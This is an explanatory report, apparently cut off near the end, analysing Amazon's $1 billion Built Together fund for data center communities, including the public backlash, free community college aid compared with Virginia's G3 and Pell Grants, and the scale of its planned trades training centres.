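# Amazon's $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Communities and Its Critics

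## What did Amazon promise, and what prompted it?

On 2 October 2026 Amazon launched Built Together, promising more than $1 billion over five years to communities that host its data centers, starting in the United States. The money is meant for community college costs, training in the skilled trades, energy-saving work on homes and public buildings, and local projects that officials and residents help choose. Amazon also published the Amazon Data Center Commitment, a list of promises about electricity bills, water, jobs, openness and reporting. The announcement came a month before midterm elections in which data centers had become a campaign issue. Critics soon calculated that the sum was about 0.1% of Amazon's AI spending.

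A data center is a building full of computers that store information and run software for people elsewhere, such as someone streaming a film or checking a bank balance. The computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment. It also has backup generators in case the grid fails. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, builds and runs the company's data centers and rents their computing power to companies and governments. Amazon opened its first data center in Virginia in 2006 and says it has invested more than $190 billion in the state since 2010, including in its second headquarters.

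AI has made data centers larger and sped up their construction. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and answering a billion users' questions takes even more chips. These chips use far more power than ordinary servers and work best close together, which favors big campuses with high-capacity power lines. D'Innocenzio (2026) recalls in *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash* that small data centers sat unnoticed in American towns for decades. Some of the new ones are much larger than football stadiums and use more energy than a small city. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 forecast for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and equipment) from $200 billion to $220 billion, though that covers more than data centers.

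### The opposition by early October 2026

Opponents usually complain that data centers push up energy bills, strain local infrastructure and leave residents with few lasting benefits. They had begun to block or delay projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That total includes projects that were only delayed, so it overstates how much construction opponents stopped.

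Governments had begun to act as well. In July New York imposed a moratorium, banning permits for large data centers statewide for one year, according to InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), which relays a BBC News report. In September protesters gathered at the Oregon capitol to demand a three-year moratorium. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, counted more than 100 moratoriums under consideration around the country. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, were also objecting to Amazon's plan for an 800,000-square-foot project on a former university campus, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Amazon's answer to data center backlash*.

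Secrecy had made the distrust worse. Companies looking for sites often asked local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that bar officials from sharing what they learn. Pima County, Arizona, signed one with AWS on 1 March 2023 over a development known as Project Blue. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) reports that the county could not reveal even that talks were under way without AWS's written consent, except where public-records law required it. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reports that a Google agreement with a water and sewer authority in Georgia reached reporters with many pages blacked out. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich has said that lack of transparency is the complaint she hears most often. Residents learn of a project once it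 has its permits, and their officials may have signed an NDA long before that.

Opinion polls also showed opposition to data centers. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of people said they would oppose an AI data center where they live, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, reports that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed a data center. In Virginia, which has more experience of data centers than any other state, a *Washington Post*-Schar School poll the same month found that 35% of people were comfortable with a new one being built there.

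Polls on national policy are perhaps more telling than questions about a nearby building, which tend to bring out opposition to almost anything large. About 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, favored limiting the number of new data centers, according to AP-NORC polling that D'Innocenzio's Associated Press report cited on the day of Amazon's announcement. A majority were also "extremely" or "very" concerned about data centers' effects on local electricity prices or water supplies. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, a WIRED article from June, reported that more than half backed an outright moratorium in a poll for the climate outlet Heatmap. Supporting a limit is different from supporting a halt, and none of these polls measured whether money for the host community would change anyone's mind.

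Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm had warned the party could lose a seat over anger about data centers, and that candidates in close races were not repeating President Donald Trump's praise for the jobs and taxes that data centers bring. A week later, Levy (2026) of the Associated Press wrote that local opposition had transformed the midterm elections and disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies.

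### Garman's argument for building

Amazon replied with a long post under Garman's name, *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). It begins with the interstate highways, which the federal government started to build in 1956 for defense and trade. Garman describes data centers as the largest infrastructure project since then, paid for by private companies rather than taxpayers. The comparison fits the national benefit better than the local one. An interstate gave nearby residents a road they could drive on, whereas someone who lives beside a data center gets no better use of the cloud than someone a thousand miles away. Much of Built Together reads as an attempt to provide that missing local benefit.

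Garman argues that other countries want the economic and military advantages of AI, and that the ones that lead will shape the technology and gain the most from it. He warns that if the moratoriums pass, the United States could be "writing its own losing ticket". It is hard to judge from the number of proposals how much they would slow the country down, because a developer may respond to a county ban by moving to the next county, while a ban across a state the size of New York is harder to avoid.

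In the most contentious passage, Garman cites "widespread reports" that various countries are deliberately spreading misinformation about data centers to trick Americans into slowing down. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a study by a digital risk company, identified coordinated campaigns from Russia and China, among others, in the first half of the year. About 200 suspected Chinese accounts had been posting against data centers on X, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), and Republicans on a House committee had asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign propaganda.

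The evidence goes against the post's implication that the foreign campaigns worked. Eight days before the post appeared, the fact-checking organization PolitiFact concluded that similar claims by Trump and other Republicans exaggerated China's role. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the finding as politicians overstating the effect of foreign campaigns on a movement that spans the political spectrum and nearly every state. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that foreign actors exploit the debate but did not manufacture it, and that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success". Alethea likewise describes the campaigns as adding to genuine local opposition. OpenAI investigated Chinese accounts of this kind and saw no sign that they had succeeded, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

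Garman, whom PolitiFact was not checking, words his claim more carefully than the president does. He says the attempts exist and leaves the reader to infer that they matter. But that inference is convenient for a company that wants to build data centers. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argues that it is easier to dismiss what critics say once they look like foreign agents. Richards points to the investor Kevin O'Leary, who claimed "irrefutable" evidence that protesters against his Utah data center were proxies for China, later admitted he had none, and now faces a defamation suit.

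The rest of the rebuttal deals with what Garman calls myths, mostly about water and electricity. He says that data centers' direct water consumption is about 0.5% of US industrial use, and that golf courses use some 200 times as much water as all of Amazon's data centers. He also says that a typical data center uses 170,000 gallons a day, not the widely repeated five million, and that Amazon's average one uses less than 13,000, about as much as 42 households.

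These numbers are evidence against the claim that data centers are draining the country, but they are less relevant to a town worried about its water supply in a dry August. Amazon says that in Spotsylvania County, Virginia, it cools its servers with outside air for about 96% of the year and needs water only in the hottest hours. If a site with Amazon's average consumption used all its water in 4% of the year, it would draw about 325,000 gallons a day during those hours, 25 times the average. In Spotsylvania itself, the cooling water will be treated wastewater, which reduces the demand on drinking supplies. The 0.5% figure also excludes the water used to generate electricity and make chips, which critics count.

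Garman blames rising electricity prices on an old grid that utilities failed to expand before the demand arrived. Prices have risen in some states with many data centers, such as Illinois and New York, and fallen in others, such as Indiana and Mississippi. This is fair evidence against a simple rule that data centers raise bills, but it can't show what prices would have been without them. InternetUA notes that an independent watchdog recently named data centers as the main cause of a 76% rise in prices over a year on the largest US grid. The effect on bills probably depends a good deal on the contract. In Indiana, Amazon guarantees that it will pay one utility for at least 80% of the power it expects to need, even if it uses less, so other customers don't have to cover the cost if its forecast is too high.

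### What Built Together offers

Other companies had tried to reduce opposition with money before Amazon did. Microsoft pledged in January to cover the electricity and grid costs of its facilities, and Meta said in March that it had put more than $550 million into water and wastewater systems in its data center communities. Amazon's Built Together covers more of ordinary household life than either. Its three parts are education and work, energy and water, and flexible money for local needs. The targets below come from Osmonbekov's account of the program, and the mention of water projects comes from D'Innocenzio.

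| Part | What Amazon says it will fund | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | Community college costs left after financial aid, for certain certificates and associate degrees | Access for more than 300,000 students over five years |
| Education and work | Skilled trades centers that train people for jobs with Amazon and its construction partners | Up to 100,000 workers a year by the end of 2028 |
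| Energy and water | Energy-efficiency upgrades, along with water conservation projects | More than 30,000 homes and more than 300 schools and community buildings |
| Flexible local money | Needs such as roads, parks, fire equipment, affordable housing and food assistance | Yearly funding, with reports on results |

The homes and buildings are the only items in the table that an outsider could simply count at the end of five years. The 300,000 students are people who could gain access to free college, and many of them may never enroll. The figure of "up to 100,000" workers a year is a maximum.

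Amazon says the money is in addition to what it already spends on communities. Garman said the company had spent more than $1 billion over the previous three years in places with a large data center presence, or roughly $330 million a year. Built Together averages about $200 million a year. Host communities will together receive more than $500 million a year if the older spending continues, but they could receive less than before if the new program gradually absorbs it. Later in the autumn, Amazon was calling Built Together its "community investment framework" for the places where it runs data centers, a label broad enough to cover both kinds of projects.

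### The Data Center Commitment

The Commitment covers how Amazon builds and runs its data centers, while Built Together covers what it gives away. Under the Commitment, the company will publish its energy and water use every year, *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026) reported. That could matter because the United States has no federal or state rules requiring technology companies to report those figures, and researchers have been asking for independent study of them. The change that drew the most local coverage, including WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026), was the end of NDAs with government agencies on data center projects. But Amazon has not said whether it has released agencies from agreements they had already signed, Novaknown points out, so a county in Pima's position cannot assume that it is free to talk. Nor did Amazon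 mention contractors, so a firm working on its behalf might still be able to ask a county for secrecy. Microsoft had taken a broader step in March. Three weeks after Amazon's announcement, *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) reported that Google and Meta had said they would be more open too.

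## Who would get free community college, and what would it cover?

Amazon has offered to cover certain community college certificates and associate degrees in the places where it runs data centers, paying whatever students still owe after financial aid. Community colleges are public colleges that usually charge much less than universities. An associate degree takes about two years of full-time study, and a certificate usually takes a year or less. Palmer (2026), in *Free Community College Part of Amazon's $1B Data Center Plan*, says the programs would be in fields such as heating and air conditioning (HVAC), IT, health care, education, public safety and advanced manufacturing. Students taking general courses before transferring to a university would presumably not qualify.

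Amazon's estimate of 300,000 counts students who would have access to the offer. Even the number who enroll would overstate how many Amazon pays for, because other grants would cover some students' bills in full. If Amazon opened the offer to 1,000 people in a county, 400 enrolled, and 150 of those still had a bill after other grants, Amazon would pay for only 150 students, though it could truthfully report any of the three numbers as the students it helped.

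### Two students in the same class

This kind of help is called last-dollar aid because it pays only the costs left after all other grants. The most important of these is the Pell Grant, which the federal government gives to undergraduates from lower-income families. The maximum Pell Grant for 2026-27 is $7,395, according to Federal Student Aid's *Don't Miss Out on Federal Pell Grants*.

Rappahannock Community College, in eastern Virginia, is part of Amazon's program there. Its *Tuition and Fees* lists tuition for state residents at $175 a credit this year. With other fees, a full-time student in the skilled trades pays about $5,825 for a year of 30 credits. Suppose two students in the same HVAC course each also need $1,500 worth of books, tools and exams, a made-up but plausible figure, and neither gets state aid.

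| | Student with the maximum Pell Grant | Student with no Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition and fees | $5,825 | $5,825 |
| Books, tools and exams (assumed) | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total charges | $7,325 | $7,325 |
| Pell Grant | $7,395 | $0 |
| Left for Amazon to pay | $0 | $7,325 |

Amazon pays nothing for the poorer student, whose college was already free, and more than $7,000 a year for the better-off student. The Pell Grant exceeds tuition and fees by about $1,570, and students can normally put that surplus toward rent or food. Amazon could let them keep it and pay for the books and tools itself. But its description of the Virginia program says students first use all the federal and state aid they qualify for, which suggests that the surplus would go toward the books and tools.

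Many students fall between these two. According to Federal Student Aid, a partial Pell Grant is the maximum grant minus the Student Aid Index, the government's estimate of what a family can afford. A student with an index of $4,000 would get $3,395, leaving Amazon to pay $3,930 for the same HVAC course. The smallest grant this year is $740, Mueller reports in *Pell Grant award amounts remain flat for 2026-27 academic year*. Part-time students get smaller grants, Federal Student Aid says, but they also pay for fewer credits, so the grant would still cover tuition at Rappahannock's prices for a half-time student with the maximum award.

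Under the alternative, first-dollar aid, Amazon would pay the $7,325 before any other grant was applied. The poorer student could then spend the whole Pell Grant on living costs. This would help the person who most needs it, but Amazon would be paying for students whose tuition the government already covers, and the same budget would reach far fewer people. Free-college programs usually choose last-dollar aid because it costs less.

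Living costs are a large part of the problem. Lake (2026), in *Even with aid, community college now costs $16K a year*, gives a figure almost three times Rappahannock's tuition and fees, which only makes sense if it includes housing, food and transportation. Students have to pay for those whether or not tuition is free. Amazon's offer, as described so far, doesn't cover rent, child care or wages lost by working fewer hours. Lake also describes Walla Walla Community College using a $15 million gift from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott to fill gaps in financial aid. The gift was unrestricted, so the college could decide which gaps to fill.

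### Virginia, the first known case

Amazon announced the first known college agreement under Built Together at a lunch for the 60th anniversary of Virginia's community college system. Amazon says it is giving "tens of millions of dollars" to the Virginia Foundation for Community College Education. It hasn't given an exact amount, which makes the gift hard to evaluate, since that could mean $20 million or $90 million.

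The money will help students at eight of the state's 23 community colleges: Northern Virginia, Germanna, Piedmont Virginia, Southside Virginia, Brightpoint, Rappahannock, Reynolds and Laurel Ridge. All eight serve communities where Amazon operates data centers. That rule is looser than the "data center counties" in Capelouto's summary of the national offer, because each college draws students from several counties and a student could attend one while living some distance from any data center.

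Eligible students must be pursuing credentials in one of these fields:

- health care
- IT
- skilled trades, such as electrical work, HVAC and fiber optics
- education
- public safety
- advanced manufacturing

The program covers tuition, fees, books, exams, certification, and required equipment. Amazon's examples of equipment are steel-toed boots for a construction course and scrubs for a nursing program. Covering more than tuition is sensible, because a student with free tuition can still drop out over a few hundred dollars of tools, or finish the course and be unable to afford the licensing exam.

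Virginia's colleges have also just become more expensive in some of these fields. Tuition and mandatory fees rose by $6.70 a credit this fall, and new course fees took effect in health care, the skilled trades and agriculture, according to *Virginia Community Colleges set tuition & fees for 2026-27 academic year*. At Rappahannock, the new fees are $12.50 a credit for most trades courses and $25 a credit for most health care courses, after a 50% discount for the first year. If the discount ends, a full-time health care student will owe another $750 a year. Last-dollar aid would cover the increase for students in Amazon's program, but it would also make it easier for colleges to raise prices, because fewer students would pay the increases themselves.

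### What Amazon's money adds to G3

Virginia already had a free-college program for most of these fields, called G3 ("Get a Skill, Get a Job, Get Ahead"), which began in 2021. Like Amazon's program, it is last-dollar aid. It was set up to pay for tuition, fees and books in health care, IT, skilled trades, early childhood education and public safety, for students with household incomes of up to four times the federal poverty level (now roughly $130,000 for a family of four). Full-time students poor enough to get the maximum Pell Grant could also get up to $900 a semester toward living costs, which a pure last-dollar program would not provide.

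The overlap matters for judging additionality, the extent to which money pays for something that would not have happened without it. Amazon's program pays only after federal and state aid, including G3. If the family of the HVAC student with no Pell Grant earns $100,000, G3 would pay the tuition, fees and books, and Amazon might owe a few hundred dollars for tools and exams. If the family earns $160,000, G3 would pay nothing and Amazon would owe the full $7,325.

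So in Virginia most of Amazon's tuition money probably goes to students above G3's income limit. Many of them live close to the data centers. In Loudoun County, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the country, the median household earns over $170,000. Families earning $160,000 aren't rich in northern Virginia, and many would welcome the help, but they are also the most likely to have paid for community college anyway.

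Lower-income students would gain less, but the help is perhaps better targeted. Exam fees and equipment are barriers for them, and students who miss out on aid because of gaps between programs could also benefit. Amazon's simple promise that eligible students pay nothing may reach people who have never heard of G3. The fund could also protect students if the state cut G3, though legislators might be more willing to cut it if they knew Amazon would pay instead.

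These colleges had received other public money before Amazon's gift. Zitz, writing for Germanna, lists the same eight colleges as recipients of a shared $5 million grant from the US Department of Labor. Augusta Free Press says the grant pays for training in data center construction and operations and in broadband expansion. Virginia also has FastForward, which offers courses of 8 to 12 weeks to people who want to change careers or learn a trade. The average participant is 34. Virginia Business reports that, according to a state study, people who complete a course and get the credential earn an additional $10,800 within a year. Some of them would have found better jobs without the course, so the gain isn't all due to the training. But if even a quarter of it is, a course that costs a few thousand dollars pays for itself quickly.

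Amazon's updates from other states that autumn describe smaller or different kinds of support. In Somervell County, Texas, Amazon promises support for "education and workforce pathways" under Built Together and mentions a partnership with the local school district, but no tuition aid. The Ohio updates cover technology days and classroom spaces for schoolchildren, and the Missouri updates cover $150,000 in grants to local organizations. More college agreements may follow, since the national program was not due to start until a few months after October.

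Such agreements will add more in some states than in others. Oregon and Indiana, where Amazon also has large data centers, already have state programs that make some community college courses free for some students. In a state with little aid beyond the Pell Grant, Amazon's money would more often pay for aid that students don't already get.

### How far the money could go

If Amazon spent all $1 billion on college and 300,000 students enrolled, it would have about $3,300 per student. That is less than half the cost of one year for the HVAC student with no other aid. The $1 billion also has to pay for the trades training centers, home retrofits and local projects.

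Part of the college money may last longer than five years but pay out more slowly. More than $100 million is reportedly meant for college endowments, which are invested so that their yearly returns can be spent. A typical endowment pays out 4% to 5% a year. At that rate, $100 million yields $4 million to $5 million a year, enough to pay the full $7,325 for about 550 to 680 students, compared with the 60,000 students a year that Amazon's estimate implies.

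The table shows how many of the 300,000 students Amazon could cover in full, at Rappahannock's prices, if it paid nothing for the rest. The $500 million row is only an example, since Amazon hasn't published a total for college aid.

| Money spent on college aid over five years | Average per student | Share who could get one full year ($7,325) | Share who could get two full years ($14,650) |
|---|---|---|---|
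| $1 billion, the whole program | $3,333 | 46% | 23% |
| $500 million | $1,667 | 23% | 11% |
| $100 million, spent outright | $333 | 5% | 2% |
| $20-25 million, the payout from a $100 million endowment | $67-83 | about 1% | about 0.5% |

These shares are based on prices at Rappahannock, which is fairly expensive for a community college. At the national average for tuition and fees, which is closer to $4,000 a year, the shares would be about a third higher. Many certificates also take less than a year, and many students study part-time. On the other hand, the calculation counts each student's cost as either the full amount or nothing, when many would have a partial Pell Grant and owe the rest. The most important assumption is that all 300,000 enroll. If only a third do, the average available for each student triples.

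Even with generous assumptions, the estimate is plausible only if most of the 300,000 cost Amazon little or nothing, because other grants already cover them or because they never enroll. That doesn't make the estimate dishonest, since every last-dollar program counts students whose bills somebody else pays, and some of those students wouldn't have enrolled without hearing that college was free. But multiplying 300,000 by the price of a degree would overstate the value of Amazon's gift.

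Roger Wehner, an AWS vice president, said the support would let "tens of thousands of Virginians" earn a degree or credential. If Amazon gave $50 million and 50,000 people benefited, each would get an average of $1,000, about a sixth of a year's tuition and fees in the trades at Rappahannock. That would buy boots, books and an exam for a student whose tuition G3 or Pell already covers. It wouldn't be enough to cover tuition if many of the students came from families above G3's income limit.

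How many students the gift helps each year also depends on whether the Virginia foundation spends it or invests it. Spending the $50 million over five years would provide $10 million a year, while an endowment would provide $2 million to $2.5 million a year indefinitely. An endowment suits a community that will have a data center for decades, but it would help far fewer students in the years covered by Amazon's promise.

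Tennessee pays for its free community college program, Tennessee Promise, partly from an endowment. The state put more than $300 million of lottery reserves into the endowment, and about 16,000 students used the program in its first year. Amazon's reported endowment money is about a third as large, and it would have to be divided among colleges in several states.

### What happens when community college is free

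Tennessee Promise has offered last-dollar aid to new high school graduates since 2015. Nguyen (2020), in *Free College?*, compared enrollment at Tennessee's community colleges with enrollment at similar colleges elsewhere, before and after the program began. Full-time enrollment of first-time students rose by at least 40%, a very large effect for a program that gives many of its poorest students no money. Some of these students would probably have gone to a four-year college otherwise, so the increase overstates how many more people entered higher education.

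Tennessee also gives students mentors and requires them to do community service, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money. In *Aid for All*, Carruthers and Fox (2016) studied Knox Achieves, the local program that served as the model for the state's. Participants were more likely to go to college than similar students who didn't take part, and they had earned more credits two years after high school. But students chose whether to sign up, and those who did may already have been more determined.

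In *Promise for Whom?*, Gándara and Li (2020) examined 33 free-college programs around the country. Enrollment at the eligible two-year colleges grew most, in percentage terms, among Black and Hispanic students, especially women. This is encouraging for anyone worried that last-dollar aid helps only the better-off. Most of the money may go to families who earn too much for a Pell Grant, while the extra enrollment may come from people who didn't know they could already afford college.

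Experiments in Michigan support that explanation. In *Closing the Gap* (2021), Dynarski and colleagues sent letters to a random group of high-achieving, low-income students, promising them free tuition at the University of Michigan. Most would have qualified for the same aid anyway. Yet 27% of those who got the letter enrolled there, compared with 12% of those who didn't. In a follow-up, *The Power of Certainty* (2023), Burland and colleagues tested an offer that required students to prove their financial need first. That offer led to a few more applications but had no effect on enrollment.

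Amazon's offer lies somewhere between those two letters. Students have to apply for financial aid before anyone can work out the remaining cost, and the forms put some people off. But anyone in an eligible course pays nothing, whatever their income, so Amazon can make a firm promise at the start. Making that promise clearly could matter as much for enrollment as the amount of money behind it. The Michigan students were teenagers with excellent grades, though, and a 34-year-old who wants to become an electrician may respond differently.

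Enrolling people in community college is easier than helping them finish. In Detroit, which has its own last-dollar scholarship, researchers at the nonprofit MDRC offered randomly chosen scholarship students extra help, including a coach and $50 a month. Ratledge and colleagues (2021) report in *Motor City Momentum* that these students stayed enrolled longer and earned more credits, but after three years they were no more likely to have a degree than students with the scholarship alone.

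The best results come from ASAP, a more intensive program at the City University of New York. Like Amazon's program, it would cover any tuition left after a student's grants, but ASAP also provides free textbooks, public transportation and frequent meetings with an adviser, and it requires students to attend full-time. *Doubling Graduation Rates* (Scrivener et al., 2015) reports a randomized trial in which 40% of ASAP students graduated within three years, compared with 22% of the control group. Three Ohio colleges later copied the model, and their graduation rate rose from 19% to 35%.

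Colleges also need teachers and classrooms for the extra students. *The Impact of Price Caps and Spending Cuts on U.S. Postsecondary Attainment* (Deming and Walters, 2017) used changes in state budgets to separate the effects of public colleges' spending from the effects of their prices. It found that higher spending increased enrollment and degrees, but it found no clear effect from price changes. That is somewhat at odds with the results from Tennessee, though free tuition may attract students in a way that a modest discount does not.

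Virginia's community colleges have reason to worry about capacity. Their system, Virginia's Community Colleges, says they get less than 52 cents for every dollar that supports a full-time student at the state's public universities, and that 77% of community colleges nationwide spend more per student than they do. Michael Wooten, who chairs the system's board, described this year's tuition increase as a choice between charging students more and offering them less. Amazon's aid covers what students owe, but tuition pays only part of the cost of teaching them, so a college that fills its HVAC course may still lack the money to open a second one.

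The Ohio program cost the colleges about $5,500 extra per student over three years. At that price, $100 million would provide about 18,000 students with the advisers and other support that raised graduation rates there.

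## What would the trades training centers offer?

Amazon plans to add 16 training centers for the skilled trades on or near its data center sites, at a reported cost of about $100 million. They would teach people to build and run data centers, whereas the college aid can pay for nursing or teaching courses. Amazon already has three training centers and is developing six more, so the total would be 25. By the end of 2028, the centers are supposed to be preparing up to 100,000 people a year to work for Amazon or its contractors, Osmonbekov reported.

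On 4 December Amazon announced Amazon Skill Yard, a training center at a research park in Bossier City, Louisiana. Baton Rouge Business Report's *Amazon launches Louisiana training hub to support data center industry* (2026) describes it as the state's first hands-on training facility for the skilled trades. That presumably means Amazon's first there, since Louisiana's technical colleges have taught welding and electrical work for decades.

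Amazon's idea for the training centers predates Built Together. When it announced $20 billion of data centers in Pennsylvania in 2025, it promised the state a "Community Workforce Accelerator", its name for a center that teaches several trades and prepares people for jobs with AWS or its contractors. It also offered to donate equipment to local colleges and train their teachers.

### What the existing courses teach

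Two of Amazon's main courses are short. One is a two-day course in fusion splicing, which means welding glass fibers together so that light can carry data across the join. Amazon then connects students with companies that install fiber.

The other is a paid four-week pre-apprenticeship. At Germanna Community College in Virginia, Zitz reports, students get an overview of electrical work, HVAC, mechanical systems and data center operations, then choose one to pursue afterward. Amazon wrote the curriculum with its contractors. Graduates receive industry credentials and a guaranteed interview with AWS or a contractor.

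Blue Mountain Community College, in eastern Oregon, has a longer program for data center technicians. *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers* (Valley, 2026) describes Louis Maxcy, a student who started in September 2025 on a scholarship. AWS hired him in the spring, and he finished in June with a certificate and a job less than ten minutes' drive away. Amazon has committed more than $700,000 to scholarships at the college.

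The results below come from Amazon's local news updates and, for Blue Mountain, from its undated profile *Teacher works with AWS to open up tech careers in rural community*.

| Course | Length | Cost or pay | Results Amazon has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber splicing workshop | Two days | Usually free | 80 people at one event in North Carolina, including high school students who took a four-hour version |
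| Pre-apprenticeship | Four weeks | Trainees get paid | 20 graduates from one course in Oregon this year |
| Technician program at Blue Mountain | About nine months | Tuition, with scholarships for some | More than 80 people helped into cloud computing jobs since 2015 |

None of these numbers gives the share of trainees who finished or found work. Amazon also publishes stories about individual graduates, such as Hanson Tram, who took the pre-apprenticeship in Mississippi and became an AWS technician in February 2025. But Tram moved to Mississippi for the course, so the story is weak evidence that the training helps people who already live near a data center.

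The Blue Mountain result is the most useful because it is a count of jobs, but the number is small. Amazon employs more than 2,500 people in its eastern Oregon data centers, so even if the program has placed several times as many people since the profile appeared, most of the workforce did not come through it.

### What 100,000 workers a year would require

Amazon reports that its training has reached more than 10,000 learners and teachers so far. The new target is ten times that number every year. For teachers, Amazon runs a one-day workshop about data centers and the careers they offer.

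If 25 centers trained 100,000 people a year, each would train 4,000. The number in the building at once would depend on the length of the course. This table assumes that each center is open 50 weeks a year and spreads its trainees evenly across those weeks.

| Course length | Trainees at each center at any one time |
|---|---|
| Two days | 32 |
| Four weeks | 320 |
| 15 weeks | 1,200 |
| A full year | 4,000 |

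The reported budget averages about $6 million for each new center. Gadsden State Community College in Alabama is building a $24 million center for manufacturing and workforce skills, according to Construction Equipment Guide. For a quarter of that price, Amazon could easily make room for 32 people to work at benches with fiber-optic cable. Making room for 320 people to work with electrical panels and cooling equipment would be much harder, though evening classes or a cheap existing building would help.

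Trainees' pay limits the program even more. At $15 an hour, a full-time trainee would earn $2,400 in four weeks. Paying 100,000 of them would cost $240 million a year, more than Built Together's entire average budget of $200 million a year. Contractors might cover some of the pay, but most of the 100,000 still seem unlikely to be able to take the paid course.

A mix of the two-day workshop and the four-week course would be feasible. If 90,000 people took the workshop and 10,000 took the course, each center would have about 60 trainees at a time, and the pay would come to $24 million a year. Amazon might also count employees whom its contractors send for a safety or equipment course. Either way, the target probably means that a typical trainee attends for days rather than months.

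National labor figures are another reason to think the courses would be short. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 80,000 job openings a year for electricians nationwide, including openings left by people who retire or change occupations. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026. If Amazon produced 100,000 qualified tradespeople a year, it would be one of the country's largest sources of them.

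### Who gains from the training

Amazon needs these workers. Amazon Web Services wrote of its fiber course in Virginia that there aren't enough skilled workers to meet demand. The $100 million for new centers is 1% of the cost of a $10 billion campus, and Amazon could easily lose more than that if a shortage of electricians delayed such a campus by a few months. The centers might well be worth building for Amazon even if nobody objected to data centers, so it is doubtful that they add to what Amazon would have paid for anyway.

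Amazon's competitors are making similar investments. In June Meta launched America's Workforce Academy, a $115 million program that offers free training and guaranteed jobs on data center construction projects, Construction Dive reported. Within a week Google had promised $50 million, according to *Google vows $50M for skilled trades training* (Phillips, 2026). Three companies committing this much in one year is fairly good evidence that the shortage is real, even if they also hope for good publicity.

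Residents can still benefit from training that serves Amazon. Employers usually underinvest in skills that workers can take elsewhere, because a competitor can hire the workers they trained. Someone who can splice fiber can work for a broadband company, and an HVAC technician can work on almost any large building. Knowing how AWS arranges its servers is less useful elsewhere. The training could also help other local builders, who compete with data centers for electricians. Electricians themselves would welcome it less, since a shortage keeps their wages high.

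Meta's program offers trainees more than Amazon's pre-apprenticeship does. Meta's program lasts five weeks and provides travel, housing and living stipends, according to Equipment World's *Want to Build Data Centers?*. Its first class graduated in August. Amazon guarantees only an interview, but WebWire's press release *America's Workforce Academy* says that all graduates of Meta's program are guaranteed jobs.

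Meta's course has still drawn criticism for being too short. Bailey Sandin, a researcher at the progressive think tank Policy Matters Ohio, argues in Midstory's *Data centers are taking over Ohio* that a few weeks can't produce workers as skilled as union members. An apprentice electrician usually spends four or five years in paid work and classes. That objection is weaker against a pre-apprenticeship, which is meant to come before longer training. But the value of a pre-apprenticeship depends on how many graduates go on to an apprenticeship, so Amazon should publish that number.

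### Jobs during construction and afterward

The centers are mainly for construction workers, because data centers need few people once they are running. Valley reports that a site with thousands of construction jobs for a few months or years may later employ several hundred people or fewer.

Amazon's own projects follow this pattern. It plans 13 buildings and at least 300 permanent jobs in Wharton County, Texas, and 21 buildings and at least 500 jobs in Richmond County, North Carolina, or about 23 to 24 jobs per building. Each of the main buildings at an Amazon campus in New Albany, Ohio, took about 600 tradespeople to construct, according to the Columbus/Central Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council's *Amazon opens two New Albany datacenters* (2025). That is roughly 25 construction workers for every permanent employee. This comparison is imprecise because the buildings in the three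 states may differ in size, and the ratio for a whole campus would be lower because crews can move between buildings.

Construction can also be quick. *AWS Brings Fusion Splicing Skills Training* (Cabling Installation & Maintenance, 2024) reported that Amazon originally promised at least 1,000 jobs at two data center complexes costing $10 billion in Madison County, Mississippi. The first section was operating just over 14 months after groundbreaking. More than 60 Mississippi companies worked on the project, so a good deal of the business stayed in the state. But a resident who began a four-year apprenticeship at groundbreaking would have been less than a third of the way through when that section opened. Much of that resident's career would depend on later projects, in Madison County or elsewhere.

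Amazon has promised at least 550 permanent jobs with its $11 billion expansion in Georgia, at least 1,250 in Pennsylvania and 550 in Somervell County, Texas. Including those in Madison, Richmond and Wharton counties, the total is about 4,150 permanent jobs, equal to about 4% of the number of people Amazon hopes to train in a single year (100,000).

Amazon often quotes larger job numbers, such as the 8,320 jobs a year it says its investment in eastern Oregon supports. That is more than three times the number of people who work in its data centers there, because it also counts jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the businesses where all these workers spend their wages. These additional jobs are real, but their number has to be estimated with an economic model, and many would not go to graduates of a trades center.

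The permanent jobs are good by local standards. Amazon says those in Wharton County will pay well above the county average, and in Maxcy's hometown of Umatilla the largest employer is a state prison. But the new jobs don't always replace all the ones a town has lost. Clinton, Mississippi, lost 280 jobs when a car-parts factory closed in 2009, and Amazon is turning the factory into a data center with at least 100 jobs.

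### What trials of similar training have found

Researchers have run several randomized trials of sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry where local employers are hiring. The results are among the best for any kind of job training in the United States.

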